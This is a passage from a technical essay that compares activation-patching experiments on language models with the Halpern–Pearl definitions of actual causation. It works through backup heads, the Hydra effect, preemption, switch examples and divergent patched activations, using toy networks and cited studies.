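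When the clean run is the actual one, every component passes the actual version of weak sufficiency, because copying its clean value into the clean run changes nothing. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition is equivalent to requiring this kind of sufficiency and also requiring that some other value of X make φ fail while the same components stay frozen. The definition therefore involves sufficiency only in the weakest sense that Beckers considers.

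A successful denoising run shows that the clean value of X produces φ on the corrupted prompt as well as the clean one. Weak sufficiency would require it to produce φ on every prompt. A head that signals where in the sentence the repeated name first appeared might restore "Mary" in the corrupted milk prompt, but in a prompt about Alice and Bob its value could at best point to one of those two names. *Characterize Then Distill* comes closer to testing weak sufficiency by copying heads into another patient's note. It also inserts the clean note's token at the decision point, so its result concerns the heads and that token together.

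Almost no single head is strongly sufficient, because other heads add to the same residual stream and could outweigh it. The whole residual stream after a given layer, at every token position, is strongly sufficient, because it determines everything later. Heimersheim and Nanda say that successful denoising implies that the patched components form a cross-section of the circuit. This property is weaker than strong sufficiency, because the experiment holds the components outside the cross-section at only one set of corrupted values. Halpern and Pearl defined a stricter notion, strong causation, which requires φ to hold under every setting of W, but they judged it too strong.

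### Different uses of the two words

Many experimenters follow the usual labels but use a continuous measure. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* tests necessity by removing a head's output and sufficiency by injecting it into a control prompt that asks a different question. In the second test, a head is credited for raising the probability of the answer even if the model still prefers another answer, so the run may still fail the first check of AC2(b).

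*Characterize Then Distill* defines the necessity score for a set of heads as the share of the clean margin lost when the set is removed, where the margin measures how strongly the model favours its decision. If m is the clean margin and m′ is the margin after removal, the score is (m − m′)/m. It exceeds 1 exactly when m′ is negative, which means the decision flips. If φ is the statement that the margin is positive, a set that scores 0.9 on a single decision fails the but-for test, even though removing it eliminates most of the margin.

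Other works test whether a circuit is sufficient by disrupting everything outside it. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) calls a circuit sufficient if performance is preserved when the outputs of all heads outside the circuit are replaced with averages. This resembles independence in the LessWrong post. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* calls the same property faithfulness and keeps "sufficiency" separate, because the rest of the circuit is hard to identify when testing a single component. A circuit can have one property and lack the other, as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example does.

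Joshi and colleagues use "sufficient" in two ways. They first say a patching experiment shows that intervening on a set of components is sufficient to shift the average output. A noising patch that breaks the behaviour is sufficient in this sense, because it changes the output. They then recommend denoising to test sufficiency and noising to test necessity. Here "sufficiency" has its usual meaning, that the clean activations are enough to produce the behaviour. Their formula for necessity tests whether the output on one particular input would have been different with the components set to zero. This is a but-for test with zero as the alternative value, and it takes one patched run on that input.

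A documentation page for a set of interpretability tools, *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, departs from the usual labels. Its activation patching score is

(L patched − L corrupted) / (L clean − L corrupted),

where the patch copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. This is a denoising score, but the page describes it as evidence of necessity and says that it does not establish sufficiency. For the clean behaviour, the OR and AND circuits contradict this reading. Each input to the OR gate scores 1 although neither is necessary, and each input to the AND gate scores 0 although both are. The description would be correct if the outcome were the failure in the corrupted run, because the score then measures how far that failure depends on the component's corrupted value.

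Bereska and Gavves give both assignments in the same survey. Their main text agrees with Heimersheim and Nanda on which patching direction goes with necessity or sufficiency, and which with AND or OR gates. The caption of their diagram reverses both pairings. One could defend the caption by treating the failure as the outcome, because noising then tests sufficiency and the failure of an AND gate has the form of an OR. But neither the caption nor the main text mentions this change of outcome, so the caption is probably a mistake and the main text is the version to follow.

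## Backup components

If a behaviour persists after noising, the patched component may have been irrelevant, or a backup may have compensated for its loss. The standard example of a backup is Billy's throw, which would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's rock had not hit it first. Halpern models the story with five variables, which can also describe a small network.

- **ST** and **BT** (Suzy throws, Billy throws) are early components that carry the signal to later heads.
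- **SH = ST** (Suzy's rock hits) is the primary head.
- **BH = BT ∧ ¬SH** (Billy's rock hits) is the backup head, which is active only if BT is active and the primary head is not.
- **BS = SH ∨ BH** (the bottle shatters) is the output, so φ is the event BS = 1.

The clean prompt sets ST and BT to 1, and the corrupted prompt sets both to 0. The table lists every single-component patch and the runs that also freeze BH.

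| Run | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BT noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SH noised | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BH noised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST noised, BH frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SH noised, BH frozen at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT noised, BH frozen at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
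| ST denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BT denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SH denoised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BH denoised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ST denoised, BH frozen at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BT denoised, BH frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising any one component leaves the output unchanged. When we noise ST, for example, the primary head turns off, the backup head turns on, and the bottle still shatters. If we also freeze BH at its clean value of 0, φ fails. This satisfies AC2(a^m) with W = {BH}, so ST = 1 is a cause of φ under all three definitions. SH = 1 is also a cause, for the same reason. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that lists every cause under the modified definition. For this example, it returns only ST = 1 and SH = 1.

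Denoising either ST or BT restores φ. This result is reliable for ST but misleading for BT. With ST at 1, SH is also 1 in every check that AC2(b) and AC2(b^u) require, so φ always holds.

### Why the backup is not a cause

Under the modified definition, BT = 1 is not a cause. SH does not depend on BT, so when we noise BT, SH stays at 1 and keeps the output at 1, whichever other components we freeze at their clean values. BT = 1 is not part of a cause either. Any group of patches upstream of BS that breaks φ has to turn SH off, so it must include ST or SH. With BH frozen at 0, noising ST or SH alone is enough to break φ, so AC3 excludes any larger group that contains BT.

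The original and updated definitions allow many more witnesses, because they also let us hold ST and SH at 0. Halpern checks the witness that sets ST to 0 and leaves the rest to the reader. The following argument covers all the witnesses.

1. BT affects the output only through BH. For φ to fail with BT at 0 and hold with BT at 1, BH must be free to respond, so it belongs to Z and not to W.
2. Since φ fails with BT at 0, SH must be 0 in that run. SH does not depend on BT, so it is still 0 when we return BT to 1.
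3. AC2(b) requires φ to hold when we restore any part of Z to its clean values. The clean value of BH is 0. Restoring it leaves both heads at 0, and φ fails.

AC2(b^u) includes the same check, so BT = 1 is not a cause under the updated definition either. The patching run in the last row of the table rules it out by denoising BT while freezing BH at 0. An experimenter who stops at plain denoising would report that BT produced the behaviour, although in the clean run its signal did not get past the backup head, which was inactive.

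Noising ST and denoising BT produce the same run, since both leave ST at 0 and BT at 1. If we freeze BH at 0 in that run, φ fails. This counts in favour of ST as a cause because it shows that φ depends on ST, and against BT because it violates the sufficiency clause.

BH is 0 in both unpatched runs, so freezing it at its clean or corrupted value gives the same result, and patching it alone from one run into the other has no effect. This is true of any prompt pair we could use to study preemption in this network, because BH is 0 whenever the primary head is active, as it must be in the clean run, or φ fails, as it must in the corrupted run. Real heads have graded activations that usually differ between the two runs, and when they do, the source of the frozen value matters.

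### Preemption and redundancy look alike

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, in which either component is enough. Patching single components gives the same results for ST and BT as for A and B in the OR circuit. Noising either one alone leaves φ in place, and denoising either one restores it. But both inputs to an OR gate are causes under the original and updated definitions, whereas BT is not a cause under any definition.

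An experimenter needs to treat the backup head as a separate variable to distinguish a backup from a redundant partner. If the model contains only ST, BT and BS, its single equation is BS = ST ∨ BT, which has the same form as the OR version of the forest fire. BT = 1 is then a cause under the older definitions and part of a cause under the modified one. Adding SH and BH lets the model represent the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, so BT = 1 is no longer a cause or part of one. Someone who patches whole layers may therefore be unable to tell a backup from a redundant partner if the relevant heads share a layer.

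Patching a connection instead of a component can also reveal the primary head. If we corrupt only what SH sends directly to the output, BH still receives SH's clean value and stays at 0. φ then fails, as it does when we noise SH with BH frozen. Wang and colleagues' path patching to the final state of the residual stream also holds every other head at its clean value. This helps explain why it found the name mover heads even though GPT-2 small has backups for them.

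### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered these backups in 2022 by replacing the outputs of the name mover heads with averages. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) recount in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a backup name mover then became active, and heads that normally suppress the correct name did so less. McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B, using replacement values from other prompts for the same task. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the compensation in that study was about 70% of the original contribution.

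To see how partial compensation affects a verdict, suppose that L is 3 in the clean run and that one head contributes 2 of this. When we remove that head's contribution, a backup that contributed nothing in the clean run replaces 70% of it.

- Plain noising leaves L = 3 − 2 + 1.4 = 2.4.
- Noising with the backup frozen leaves L = 3 − 2 = 1.

The result for φ depends on the threshold τ.

| Threshold | Plain noising | Backup frozen | What the two runs establish |
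|---|---|---|---|
| τ below 1 | φ holds | φ holds | no verdict on the head |
| τ from 1 up to 2.4 | φ holds | φ fails | a cause, found only by freezing |
| τ from 2.4 up to 3 | φ fails | φ fails | a cause, found either way |

If a head contributes x to L and the backup replaces a fraction r of that contribution, plain noising lowers L by (1 − r)x and frozen noising lowers L by x. Freezing changes the verdict only if the threshold falls between the two resulting values of L, a range of width rx. The rock-throwing network corresponds to r = 1, where plain noising has no effect on L.

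Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a head with a lossy backup usually remains visible, because 30% of a large contribution is still a sizeable effect. This is true of a continuous measurement, which would show a drop of 0.6 here. But φ still holds with the usual threshold of zero, because the model prefers the correct name even in the frozen run.

The head may still be part of a larger cause. Suppose a second head supplies the remaining 1 and has no backup. Noising both heads with the backup frozen brings L to 0, so φ fails at τ = 0. Noising only one head never brings L to 0, whichever components we freeze at their clean values. The two heads together are therefore a cause under the modified definition, and by Theorem 2.3 each head is a cause under the older definitions. If the backup is not frozen, noising both heads leaves L at 1.4, so the experimenter misses the pair.

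### Measuring compensation by freezing it

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran this comparison on the two-names task in six Pythia language models. They set the outputs of heads that retrieve the correct name to zero, only scaling down the last head where necessary to keep the damage similar across models. They measured the drop in the logit difference under three conditions: with every other component free to respond, with selected backup heads frozen at their clean outputs, and with copy-suppression heads frozen as well. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a name that the network is about to predict, so they lower it less when the retrieval heads contribute less to it.

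The table shows averages, rounded to two decimal places, over 2,000 prompts that Gupta and colleagues had not used to choose the heads. The lost contribution is the amount the damaged heads stopped adding directly to the logit difference. A negative drop means the logit difference rose.

| Model size | Lost contribution | Drop, nothing frozen | Drop, backups frozen | Drop, backups and suppressors frozen |
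|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the rest of the network made up for the entire loss, so removing only the retrieval heads caused no harm on average. In the three largest models, more than half of the loss reached the output. Freezing the backups increased the harm in every model. In the 2.8B model, it raised the harm well above the lost contribution, because a head that can't respond also changes what later components receive. The control was to freeze heads that had responded little.

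These runs have the form of AC2(a^m), with zero or a scaled-down output as the alternative value and the frozen heads at their actual values at the answer position. However, they don't identify causes of the network's preference for the correct name, because the clean logit difference averaged about 4 to 5 in these models, so on an average prompt the preference survived every condition in the table. The runs show that plain removal can badly underestimate the effect of a group of heads, and that the error can differ between a small model and a large one.

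The number of responding heads also varied between models. Gupta and colleagues needed one backup head to cover 90% of the positive response in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model. Freezing only the most obvious backup head could therefore expose the primary heads in one model but not in another.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in GPT-2 small in *Slaying the Hydra*, using corrupted values instead of zeros. With plain noising, the name movers had an average effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so the backups looked more important. They then froze various sets of downstream components at their clean values and averaged the effects over these sets. This raised the name movers' average effect to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60. They call the frozen components a "witness", a term they take from Halpern. But his definition requires only one witness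 that makes φ fail, so the average effect over many witnesses can be small even when such a witness exists.

The figure of 0.74 also shows how the rock-throwing model differs from the real network. Noising BH has no effect in the model because its value is 0 in both runs, but noising the backup name movers has a clear effect in the network. Their values must therefore differ between the clean and corrupted runs, and that difference must affect the output even while the name movers are intact.

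### Backups that were already active

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that apparent backup components are usually ones that oppose the main signal in the clean run and oppose it less when an experimenter weakens it. They tested this in four instruction-tuned models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

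They varied the core's signal along a scale instead of removing it in one step. A value of 1 leaves the core as it was in the clean run. A value of −1 gives it the activation from a matched statement with the opposite answer, as in noising, and 0 is halfway between. At each setting, they measured how much a downstream component contributed to the verdict. The contribution of a backup that switches on when the signal is lost should stay constant up to some point and then start to rise. The measured contributions were closer to a straight line. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at intermediate settings with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model.

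Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 downstream components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the core. The proportion may not hold for other components, because they had selected ones whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They also tested GPT-2 small on the two-names task. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal they received.

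True backups could still exist. Gupta and colleagues found that when they zeroed ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the network recovered 0.97 logits of the lost contribution. Copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 logits of this, final normalization (a rescaling step before the logits) for about 0.14, and all the other heads and MLPs for the remaining 0.51. Some of those other components may have become more active, and others may have stopped opposing the answer, but the total does not separate the two effects. The two studies are therefore compatible, and it is still unknown how much self-repair comes from components that were previously idle.

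This matters for the Halpern–Pearl definitions because freezing a component that opposes the behaviour keeps its opposition in place. In a toy network, A and B are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. N copies A and opposes the behaviour. The logit difference is L = 3A + B − 2N − 0.5, and φ is the event L > 0.

| Run | A | B | N | L | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | holds |
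| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | fails |
| A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | holds |
| A noised, N frozen at its clean value | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | fails |
| B noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | holds |

Noising either A or B lowers L by 1, so they have the same total effect. Yet A = 1 is a cause under all three definitions, because φ fails when we noise A and freeze N. This intervention removes the 3 that A adds but keeps the 2 that N subtracts only because A is active. Under the modified definition, B = 1 is neither a cause nor part of one, because noising B alone never breaks φ and AC3 excludes any group containing both A and B. Under the older definitions, B = 1 is a cause, with A and N both held at 0 as the witness.

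Halpern discusses a similar variant of the bodyguard example, in which an assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added an antidote. The victim survives, but he would also have survived if the bodyguard had done nothing. All three definitions count the antidote as a cause of his survival, because he dies if we freeze the poison and remove the antidote. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable and uses the normality ranking to address it. A head that activates its own suppressor has the same structure. Frozen noising can therefore recover a cause that a backup hid, as with Suzy's throw, but it can also credit a component for counteracting suppression that the component itself triggered. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) raises the more general question of why a dependence that appears only when we ignore a backup should count as causation.

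### Mueller's argument about redundant causes

Mueller argues that interventions on single components systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose two neurons feed a third, and either alone brings it close to its maximum response. Removing one then changes little, so testing one neuron at a time may miss both. Mueller expects redundancy to be common because researchers can prune trained networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance. This evidence is indirect because a network may also contain parts that contribute nothing to the task.

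Mueller argues that even if a search misses only a few components, the omissions may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, patching will tend to miss the more redundant kinds, and the resulting description of the network will be biased as well as incomplete.

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that simple ablation would find the preempting component and miss only the backup. The claim about ablation is false in the rock-throwing network, where noising ST or SH alone leaves the bottle shattered, so a plain search finds neither. It is true only when compensation is partial and the cut-off is low enough for the experimenter to detect the remaining effect. In the graded example, plain noising lowers L by 0.6, so a search would keep the primary head with a cut-off of 0.5 but reject it with a cut-off of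 1.

Mueller's rule is to keep any component that either patching direction finds. In the rock-throwing network, this keeps ST, SH and BT, because denoising any of them restores φ. It also keeps BH if the experimenter is willing to set it to 1, a value it has in neither unpatched run. The result is a complete list of the parts that can shatter the bottle, which suits Mueller's aim of recovering the whole mechanism behind a behaviour. But two of those parts, BT and BH, did not contribute in the clean run. BT = 1 fails the restoration check, and BH = 1 fails AC1 because it did not occur.

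Mueller also suggests looking for backups by removing the components already found and seeing whether new ones start to matter. In the rock-throwing network, we would noise ST and then noise BT as well. φ holds after the first patch and fails after the second, which reveals the backup route. For BT, these two runs satisfy AC2(a) and pass the first check of AC2(b), with ST held at 0. Halpern rejects this witness because φ fails when we restore BH to 0. We can thus discover a backup by sequential removal, but we still need the restoration check to decide whether it was a cause.

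*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search of this kind in four models. The researchers took the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the behaviour by their measure, removed its connections from the network, and ran the same discovery method on what remained. In all four models, the best circuit they then found preserved almost none of the behaviour. They caution that a backup could still be spread over many connections or require a different search objective. The search could also miss a backup that depends on the same early components as the primary circuit, because removing the circuit's connections might cut off the backup's input.

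## Patched states that occur in neither run

Patching usually puts a network in a hybrid state, a combination of clean and corrupted values that occurs in neither unpatched run. Any test of what would have happened needs such a state. But in some hybrid states, the output depends on a component in a way that it did not in the clean run. Freezing other components can create such a dependence, whether at their actual values or at other values.

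### A route that neither run used

The example of the loaded gun that nobody fires, used earlier as a noising experiment, also shows how denoising can mislead. Heads A, B and C, which do not affect one another, now stand for loading B's gun, B's shot and a shot from C's gun. The prisoner's death is D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, and φ is D = 1. Six of the eight possible combinations of values for A, B and C are hybrid states.

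| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A noised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B noised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A denoised | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B denoised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C denoised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Denoising A restores D by combining A = 1 from the clean run with B = 1 from the corrupted run. This combination occurs in neither unpatched run, because B is 0 in the clean run and A is 0 in the corrupted one. The original definition counts A = 1 as a cause of the clean behaviour because D depends on A when B is held at 1 and C at 0, as they are in this patched run.

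An extra run that noises only C exposes the error. D fails even though A still has its clean value, because B now has its clean value too. The updated definition requires this run, since AC2(b^u) must hold when we corrupt only part of the background. An experimenter may well have done it already, as it is the ordinary but-for test of C. The modified definition never admits the witness, because A makes a difference only while B is 1, and B's actual value is 0.

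Noising C also produces a hybrid state, yet it correctly identifies C as a cause. Denoising A goes wrong because B supports the behaviour at its corrupted value but not at its clean one. This can happen with matched prompts because a corrupted prompt carries information of its own and doesn't just lack what the clean prompt carries.

The error also shows up in a finer model. Suppose a neuron H computes the conjunction, for instance as ReLU(A + B − 1), and D = H ∨ C. H is 0 in both unpatched runs and becomes 1 when we denoise A. If we include H as a variable, A is not a cause even under the original definition. A can affect D only through H, so H must be free to respond to A, and C must be 0 for D to fail. AC2(b) then requires D to hold when we restore H to its clean value of 0, but D fails. The corresponding experiment denoises A while freezing H at its clean value, which is impossible if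 we patch only heads.

### Freezing half of a switch

Actual values can also cause problems. Lee and Bareinboim's *Productive Actual Causation* (2026) describes a switch S that sends current through one of two circuits, C₁ = S and C₂ = ¬S. A light is on if either circuit is active, so Y = C₁ ∨ C₂. With S = 1, the current flows through C₁, but if S were 0, it would flow through C₂ and the light would still be on.

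In a network, S could be an early component that decides which of two heads supplies the answer. If we change S and let both heads respond, Y stays at 1. If we also freeze C₂ at its clean value of 0, both heads are off and Y drops to 0. This satisfies AC2(a^m), so S = 1 is a cause of Y = 1 under all three definitions, even though changing S alone leaves Y at 1.

No prompt turns Y off in this network, so it has no corrupted run in the usual sense. We can create one by adding a gate G to both heads, so that C₁ = S ∧ G and C₂ = ¬S ∧ G. The clean prompt sets S and G to 1, and the corrupted prompt sets both to 0.

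| Run | S | G | C₁ | C₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S noised, C₂ frozen at its clean value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As before, plain noising and denoising both fail to find S, but noising it with C₂ frozen identifies it as a cause. Frozen noising identified Suzy's throw as a cause in the same way. In both experiments we noise an early component, freeze a later one that would have taken over, and see the behaviour disappear. Most people accept that Suzy's throw is a cause but deny that the switch is one.

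S determined how the light came on, and two but-for tests already capture this: S = 1 is a but-for cause of C₁ = 1, and C₁ = 1 is a but-for cause of Y = 1. One could also use this role to defend the verdict on the switch. Halpern's defence of mechanism variables in the forest fire would apply here, since interpretability researchers usually care about the mechanism. But reporting the two links separately avoids suggesting that changing S would stop the behaviour.

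Whether S is a cause also depends on the size of the components. Halpern discusses an engineer who diverts a train from the left-hand track to the right-hand one, where both tracks rejoin before the destination. Flipping the switch is a cause of the train's arrival under all three definitions if one variable records whether the train went left and another whether it went right, but under none of them if a single variable records which track it took. Likewise, if we patch C₁ and C₂ together as one layer, we can't freeze C₂ alone, so S is no longer a cause.

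### Freezing only what the patch leaves alone

Lee and Bareinboim trace the difficulty to two ideas of causation: dependence, where the outcome would change if the cause did, and production, where the cause brings about the outcome through a chain of intermediate events. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it. The switch seems to make a difference only when we hold one circuit fixed. Their definition requires both dependence and production. X = x is a cause of an outcome if some alternative value x′ and some set W of other variables meet three conditions.

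1. **Dependence.** Every variable in W keeps its actual value when we change X alone to x′. The outcome fails when X is at x′ and W is at some chosen setting, which need not be actual. No smaller selection from X and W can make the outcome fail, whatever values we give the selected members of W.
2. **Production.** Some path from X to the outcome avoids W. Each variable between the two ends changes its value in the run just described and is itself a cause of the outcome.
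3. **Asymmetry.** If X had been x′ from the start, X = x′ would not meet the first two conditions as a cause of the same outcome.

Under the dependence condition, we cannot freeze a component that responds to the patch, such as a downstream backup, even at its clean value. We can corrupt the backup's input, as long as that input does not respond to the patch.

In the rock-throwing network, noising ST turns on the backup head BH, so we may not freeze BH. BT does not respond to ST, so we may hold it at its corrupted value of 0. Noising ST and BT together breaks φ, but noising either alone does not. The production condition holds because the primary head SH changes and is itself a cause. Lee and Bareinboim show that the asymmetry condition also holds, so ST = 1 is a cause. When we test BT, we may hold SH at 0, but BH is then 0 in the patched run, as in the clean run, so the production condition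 fails.

The switch has no comparable witness. Both C₁ and C₂ respond to S, so we may freeze neither. In the version with a gate, G does not respond to S, but corrupting G turns Y off even when S is unchanged, which the dependence condition rules out. That condition also rules out the loaded gun, because noising C alone makes D fail.

The restriction also changes the result for the network in which N copies A and opposes the behaviour. Under the modified definition, A was a cause because we could freeze N, but B was not a cause, although noising either one had the same effect on L. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, we may not freeze N while patching A, but we may corrupt B. Noising A and B together breaks φ, noising either alone does not, and both meet the remaining conditions, so they receive the same verdict. In the example where a bodyguard's antidote prompts the assassin to add the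 poison, we may not hold the poison fixed, so the antidote is not a cause of the victim's survival.

#### Where the restriction goes wrong

A rule about freezing cannot exclude every switch. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, X selects which of two inputs, Z and Q, reaches the output:

Y = (X ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ Q).

A head that reads from one of two token positions, both of which contain the answer, would behave like this. When X, Z and Q are all 1, Y is 1 whichever input X selects. But Q does not respond to X, so we may set Q to 0, and then changing X to 0 makes Y 0. Only the asymmetry condition rejects X = 1 here. If X had actually been 0, then X = 0 would have passed the other conditions by the same reasoning, with Z set to 0 as background. An experimenter can check this by repeating the test with the X-noised run as the new baseline.

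The definition can also reject a component that alone produced the output in the clean run. Suppose one component T feeds both the primary head and its backup, so that SH = T and BH = T ∧ ¬SH. We may not freeze BH while testing SH, and corrupting T alone removes the behaviour, so SH = 1 is not a cause. Lee and Bareinboim do not discuss this case, but it follows from their conditions. It could be common in language models, where a head and its backup may read much the same information. SH passes if we give each path from T its own copy of T, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do, because we can then corrupt only the copy that feeds the backup.

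Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge a related failure. If Billy refrains from throwing because he sees Suzy throw, the definition treats the story as a switch. They suggest letting the outcome record whose rock broke the bottle, which makes Suzy's throw a but-for cause. They also suggest declaring Billy's throw a voluntary act that we may hold fixed, as the law does when a free decision breaks a causal chain. The second suggestion doesn't apply to a network, which has no voluntary acts, but an experimenter could follow the first by defining an outcome that records which head supplied the answer.

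The dependence condition is also hard to meet when activations are continuous, because it requires that the background variables cannot make the outcome fail by themselves at any of their possible values. In an example with a lamp and three three-position switches, this requirement rules out one switch as a cause because each of the others could turn off the lamp alone. A head that can take any vector as its value could probably break almost any behaviour alone, so hardly any background would be acceptable, and the definition would identify few causes other than but-for causes. The definition is useful for patching only if each component is limited to a few values, such as its clean and corrupted ones.

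### Halpern's alternatives: normality and richer models

In the approach that Halpern developed with Christopher Hitchcock, a witness counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. In the railway switch example, the witness that makes the engineer's action a cause is a world in which the switch points left but the train does not take the left-hand track. This witness does not count, because a world where the train doesn't follow the switch is less normal than the actual one.

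The witness for Suzy is similarly odd, because Billy's accurate throw fails to hit even though Suzy does not throw. To keep this witness and discard the one for the train, we would have to judge a missed throw more normal than a train that ignores the switch. That judgment may be reasonable, but it comes from our knowledge of rocks and trains. We have no comparable knowledge for frozen noising, which in each case holds a head at 0 when the head's equation gives 1. Lee and Bareinboim instead separate the two cases by which components respond to which, and the network contains that information.

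Normality also gives the wrong answer in some versions of the railway story. Suppose the model records whether each track is blocked. When both are clear, the flip counts as a cause of the train's arrival under the original and updated definitions, because they let us suppose that the left-hand track is blocked. That supposition is abnormal, so Halpern and Hitchcock could set it aside. But Halpern reports an objection from Schumacher, who considered the case in which both tracks are blocked and the train does not arrive. Under the same two definitions, the flip counts as a cause of the failure because we can suppose that the left-hand track is clear, which is more normal than what happened. Under the modified definition, the flip is a cause in neither case, because we cannot change whether a track is blocked. Lee and Bareinboim's asymmetry condition also rejects both causal claims, since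 the two positions of the switch play matching roles.

Explaining some intuitions about causation does seem to require normality. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, a bodyguard who adds an antidote to unpoisoned coffee is a cause of the victim's survival, because the case has the form of an OR gate. They regard normality as a separate layer that one can add to any structural definition, and prefer to judge the structural part first. This order is practical for patching, because an experimenter can check the structural conditions before deciding what counts as normal in a network.

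Halpern's other remedy is to add variables that describe the mechanism. This worked for the loaded gun, where including the neuron H corrected the original definition's verdict, but not for the switch, where adding separate variables for the two circuits created the unwanted verdict. Lee and Bareinboim recount Halpern's proof that repeatedly adding variables can make a verdict alternate endlessly between cause and non-cause, even if every addition preserves all the earlier dependencies. Assumptions about normality can stop the alternation. Lee and Bareinboim prove that under their definition a verdict of non-cause becomes stable in certain cases, including Halpern's example, but they leave open whether refinement preserves verdicts in general. A researcher who moves from layers to heads and then to neurons has no guarantee that the verdicts will settle.

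### Measuring how far patched activations diverge

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* compares patched activations with those that a model produces on ordinary inputs. It covers three methods, which its experiments apply to Llama-based language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds to an activation the average difference between two conditions.
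- **Sparse autoencoders** rebuild an activation from a set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once.
- **Boundless DAS** learns new coordinates for an activation and swaps some of them between two prompts.

The comparison uses the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than a matched set of natural activations was. The distance depends on the scale of the activations, so there is no general threshold above which a divergence counts as large. The paper cautions that these results do not show that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

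None of the three is plain noising or denoising, which copies a component's whole value from a real run. That value is natural for the component, so only its combination with other components' values can be new. The paper proves that replacing coordinates of one natural activation with those of another always gives a natural activation, whichever coordinates are replaced, only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others.

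A patched state can fall outside the natural range even when each of its parts is natural. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. The same can happen when patching combines components from different runs, because a network's components all depend on the same prompt and so vary together.

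#### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence doesn't undermine a claim about the output if the later computation is insensitive to it. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a matrix M, adding a vector v with Mv = 0 to the input doesn't change the product. If later layers respond only to the sign of a signal, a patch can give the signal an unusual size without changing the result. The same divergence could still invalidate a claim about individual steps within that computation.

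A patch can do harm when it activates what the paper calls a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a toy classifier adds the outputs of three neurons and outputs A if the sum is positive. The third neuron is inactive on every natural input. Adding the mean difference between the classes to one class B input turns on this neuron alone, with an output of 0.5, so the classifier outputs A. The patch therefore produces the expected output through a pathway that no natural input uses. Neuron H in the loaded-gun network behaves similarly, even though we copied every patched value from a real run.

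A patch can also change a model's behavior in ways that do not appear on the tested prompts. In an extended version of the classifier, the same patch yields class A as long as a separate context signal stays below 0.75. Above 0.75, the classifier switches to a third class, even though the signal would have to reach at least 1 to produce that class without the patch. Such changes on other prompts refute a claim that the component plays the same role across prompts, but leave a verdict of actual causation intact because it concerns only one context.

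Another of the paper's examples matters more for the Halpern–Pearl definitions, because it needs only plain noising. A layer computes

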